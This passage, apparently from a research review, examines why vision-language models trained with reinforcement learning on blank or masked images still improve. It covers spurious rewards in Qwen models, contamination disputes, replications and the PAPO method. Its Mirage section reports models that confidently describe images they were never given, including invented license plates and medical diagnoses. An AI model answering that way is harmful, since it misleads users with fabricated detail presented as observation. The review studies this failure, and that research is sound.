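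Results can differ on other benchmarks. *Thinking with Deltas* tested models after reinforcement learning and found that average accuracy with text alone was 3.7 points lower than with the image in one comparison and 0.5 points higher in another. How much a model seems to need the image depends heavily on how much of each problem the text also contains.

MathVerse makes this visible because it presents the same problems with different amounts of text. "Text Dominant" versions describe most of the figure in words, and the later columns leave more of the information to the image. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

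| Training | Test image | Text Dominant | Text Lite | Vision Intensive | Vision Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intact | 54.82 | 48.73 | 45.94 | 45.81 |
| Normal | Intact | 59.77 | 50.63 | 46.70 | 47.46 |
| Blank images | Intact | 58.76 | 48.98 | 45.18 | 47.21 |
| None | Blank | 50.51 | 28.17 | 20.05 | 23.86 |
| Normal | Blank | 52.28 | 30.58 | 21.57 | 24.49 |
| Blank images | Blank | 52.28 | 27.92 | 20.56 | 26.02 |

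On Text Dominant problems, the untrained model scored only 4.3 points lower without the image. Both kinds of training helped most on these problems, with normal training adding 5.0 points and blank-image training adding 3.9. On Vision Intensive problems, normal training raised the score by 0.8 points and blank-image training lowered it by 0.8. Much of the benefit therefore appeared on problems that the model could often solve from the text.

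The breakdown doesn't fully explain the MathVerse result. Normal training scores higher in all four columns with intact images, but blank-image training scores higher overall, 48.86 against 47.56. The breakdown omits a fifth version of MathVerse, in which the whole question is printed inside the image. If all five versions count equally, the overall scores imply an accuracy on that version of about 44 per cent after blank-image training and 33 per cent after normal training. Better reasoning from text can't easily explain this gap, which may come from how each model responds to a prompt with almost no text. Without the gap, the blank-trained model's four-benchmark average would be about 52.6 instead of 53.15.

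### Competing explanations

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to better general reasoning. Some answers to corrupted problems contain sound reasoning and reach the right result, and rewarding them makes that reasoning more common. As evidence, they point out that models trained on corrupted inputs do no better on corrupted test problems than normally trained models. With blank images at test, for example, the smaller model averaged 25.5 after blank-image training and 26.1 after normal training. The models therefore hadn't just learned to guess what a missing figure contained.

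If reinforcement learning mainly strengthened the language model's reasoning, it should also help with text-only problems. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) tested this with two other methods of reinforcement learning on images and text. Both lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, two sets of text-only mathematics problems. A general improvement in reasoning therefore isn't a safe assumption, though this doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the training data and methods were different.

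A simpler explanation is that the model learned the answer format. An untrained model can lose points by putting its answer in the wrong place, and it can learn to correct this even when the images are blank. With blank images, accuracy rose very early in training, as expected if the model learned the format first. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a version that rewarded format alone, so their experiments can't separate the two effects.

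### Spurious rewards in Qwen models

Work on language models without images gives another reason for caution. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. These are the gains on MATH-500 that Shao and colleagues reported:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
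| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule stops an update once a token's probability has changed by 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach its lower limit of 0.72 but not its upper limit of 1.08. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but the rule blocks only downward moves for the 0.9 token, which leaves a net upward push. Training can thus strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen2.5-Math includes solving problems in the style of computer code.

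*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute that followed. The gains mostly did not appear in two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, or on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. One rival explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suspects memorised answers in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy rose after training on incorrect rewards. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's, and that updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Other researchers have found gains in models outside the Qwen family and think the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* considers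 the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found discrepancies between the untrained models' scores reported in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers and the official or standardised results. If an untrained model's reported score is too low, learning to answer in the expected format can look like better reasoning.

This matters for Hallucination-as-Cue because Zhang and colleagues trained only Qwen models. They rewarded correct answers rather than giving rewards at random, so the two results have at least partly different causes. But a model that improves with random rewards might improve for the same reason when trained on blank images. Training with both blank images and random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on rewarding correct answers, and training another family of models would show whether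 Qwen is a special case.

The text left in the prompt may also matter even when the reward is uninformative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Blank-image training keeps the whole text of the problem, which is much more than such an instruction.

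### Repeated runs and problems that need the image

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran a similar experiment with three random seeds for each condition. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with real images, a gray canvas, no image, or a text description of the image. Before this training, the model scored 17.5 per cent on the intact test set. Training with real images raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for descriptions, 13.7 for no image and 12.5 for the gray canvas. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gray canvas gave 78 per cent of the gain from real images (95 per cent interval, 64 to 92).

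These results confirm that training without images can provide much of the usual gain, but not that it can match or beat normal training, because even the top of the interval is below 100 per cent. However, Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on Geometry3K's own test set, while Zhang and colleagues' closest results were on other benchmarks.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether the model had only learned to give answers that the checker could read. On the 497 test questions for which the untrained model already gave a readable answer, training without images still provided 51 to 54 per cent of the normal gain, so learning to give readable answers can't explain most of the effect. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeePhys Pro* that training with every image masked also raises scores on physics problems with intact images. They deleted text, varied the share of masked images and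 controlled for format, and concluded that the gains can come from cues in the remaining text and regularities in the dataset.

If so, training without images should fail when the text contains no clues to the answer. Ye and colleagues made such problems from plots of labelled points. One problem is to find the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is at (−1, −1) in one version of the plot and (6, −1) in another, so the answer depends on the plot. Without an image, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right 0.3 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as before, at most 1.5 per cent of groups of five answers would contain a right one, compared with up to 40 per cent for Geometry3K.

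After 30 steps of training on these problems with real images, accuracy on new plots rose from 42.5 to 74.0 per cent. Training with a gray canvas gave essentially no gain with any of four random seeds. In another version, Ye and colleagues kept the images but added captions from which the model could read the answer, so it could earn the reward without learning to use the image. It earned the reward about as often, but when tested without captions, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for training on the images alone.

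Neither study measured how often models invent objects when describing an image. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean what a model writes when essential information is missing, but they report only whether its final answers are correct. A model trained on blank images could become better at mathematics and also more likely to describe things that aren't there. Comparing CHAIR or POPE scores from before and after training would test this.

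The closest evidence comes from a test in which Ye and colleagues asked models to find a named point in a plot and read its coordinates. Training on Geometry3K with a gray canvas lowered the smaller model's accuracy on this test by 2.8 points. Training with real images raised it by 1.8, which they treat as no change. Three gray-canvas runs misread many of the same plots that the untrained model had read correctly, and usually gave identical wrong answers. But some models trained on real images made the same mistakes, so the missing images can't be the only cause. Reasoning scores can also improve while a model gets worse at reading images. In two longer runs with real images and a trainable vision encoder, accuracy on the plot test fell from 45.5 to about 41 per cent, while accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5 to about 44.

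### Mirage: answering questions about absent images

Models can also invent images without being specially trained to. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images but supplied no images. A "mirage" is an answer that describes the missing image without expressing doubt. On 200 questions from 20 fields, the models gave mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With extra instructions like those common in benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Some answers included license plate numbers and medical diagnoses.

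A mirage can still lead to the right answer. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, the four models they tested kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average, and 60 to 99 per cent on individual benchmarks. They also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outperformed every leading model they compared it with and scored more than 10 per cent above radiologists on average. It had trained on about 573,000 questions from the same dataset as the test questions, so its score reflects patterns in the questions more than medical knowledge.

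The 70 to 80 per cent figure exaggerates how much the models know without images, because it includes lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues subtract the accuracy $c$ of random guessing:

$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8 per cent without images and 61.5 with them, a ratio of 71 per cent. With five options per question, $c$ is 20 per cent and the corrected ratio falls to 57. The correction can matter even more. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it reduced the ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 83 to 27 per cent.

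GPT-5.1 also did worse on most kinds of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that the model can use hidden patterns when it pretends to see an image, but not when it guesses openly. Benchmark designers often ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss many of them.

Their own remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74 to 77 per cent of the questions in three benchmarks. It would also remove many good questions by chance, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49 per cent of the time.

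GPT-5.1's accuracy on the remaining MicroVQA questions was 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. This could be because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its answer when given the image will be wrong again. Asadi and colleagues accept that the method only compares the models involved with one another, and they don't claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares answers with and without the image, and tests whether mirages can be detected from a model's internal representations.

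### Perception-Aware Policy Optimization

A corrupted image can also help training when the model sees the real one as well. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 mistakes by a GRPO-trained model and attributed 67 per cent of them to misreading the image, such as assigning a label to the wrong side of a triangle. Their method, PAPO, therefore adds a reward for depending on the image.

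The model answers from the intact image $I$, as in ordinary GRPO. PAPO then calculates how probable the same answer $o$ would be with a copy $I_{\text{mask}}$ in which, for example, 60 per cent of the patches are hidden. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathcal J_{\text{PAPO}}=\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\big]-\eta_1 H-\eta_2 H_{\text{mask}}$$

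where $q$ is the question and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added divergence. $H$ and $H_{\text{mask}}$ measure how uncertain the model is with each image, and their weights $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ keep training stable. The divergence is zero if hiding most of the image makes no difference to the answer. Under Hallucination-as-Cue, a model can earn the full reward without using the image, whereas here the same behavior would forgo part of the objective.

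The added term applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so by itself it encourages the model to depend on the image but not to read it accurately. Only the ordinary GRPO reward favors correct answers. mDPO's image comparison, by contrast, raises the probability of an answer already marked as preferred.

With the same training data and rewards, PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine test sets from 58.8 to 61.7. More than half of that gain came from one object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 per cent. The other eight gained about 1.3 points on average. The 3-billion-parameter model's average rose from 47.9 to 49.9. Wang and colleagues also report a relative gain of 17.5 per cent over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but DAPO's training had collapsed in that comparison.

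As with image noise, the amount of masking mattered, and hiding 60 to 80 per cent of the patches worked best. A completely black image helped less and made training more likely to collapse, perhaps because the model can distinguish it from a real image without learning what the image contains. Choosing patches at random worked better than hiding the most prominent objects. In HII-DPO, by contrast, hiding the expected object worked better than hiding a random one, but HII-DPO also changed which answer was correct.

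Too much weight on the image was harmful. With $\gamma$ at 0.02, the smaller model averaged 49.9, but at 0.04 its average fell to 34.4, far below ordinary GRPO. The divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it without answering better. Collapsed models began to write words unrelated to the problem. Larger models were more sensitive, and the two uncertainty terms prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04.

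Wang and colleagues also combined PAPO with NoisyRollout on the smaller model. NoisyRollout alone averaged 50.6, slightly more than PAPO alone, and the combination reached 51.9. The two methods therefore seem to help in partly different ways, although NoisyRollout lowered the score on four of the nine test sets.

In a second manual analysis, perception errors were 30.5 per cent less common with PAPO than with GRPO. This is more direct evidence of improved perception than final-answer accuracy is, but it covers only mistakes made in solving problems. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether PAPO also makes a model less likely to invent objects when it describes a photograph.
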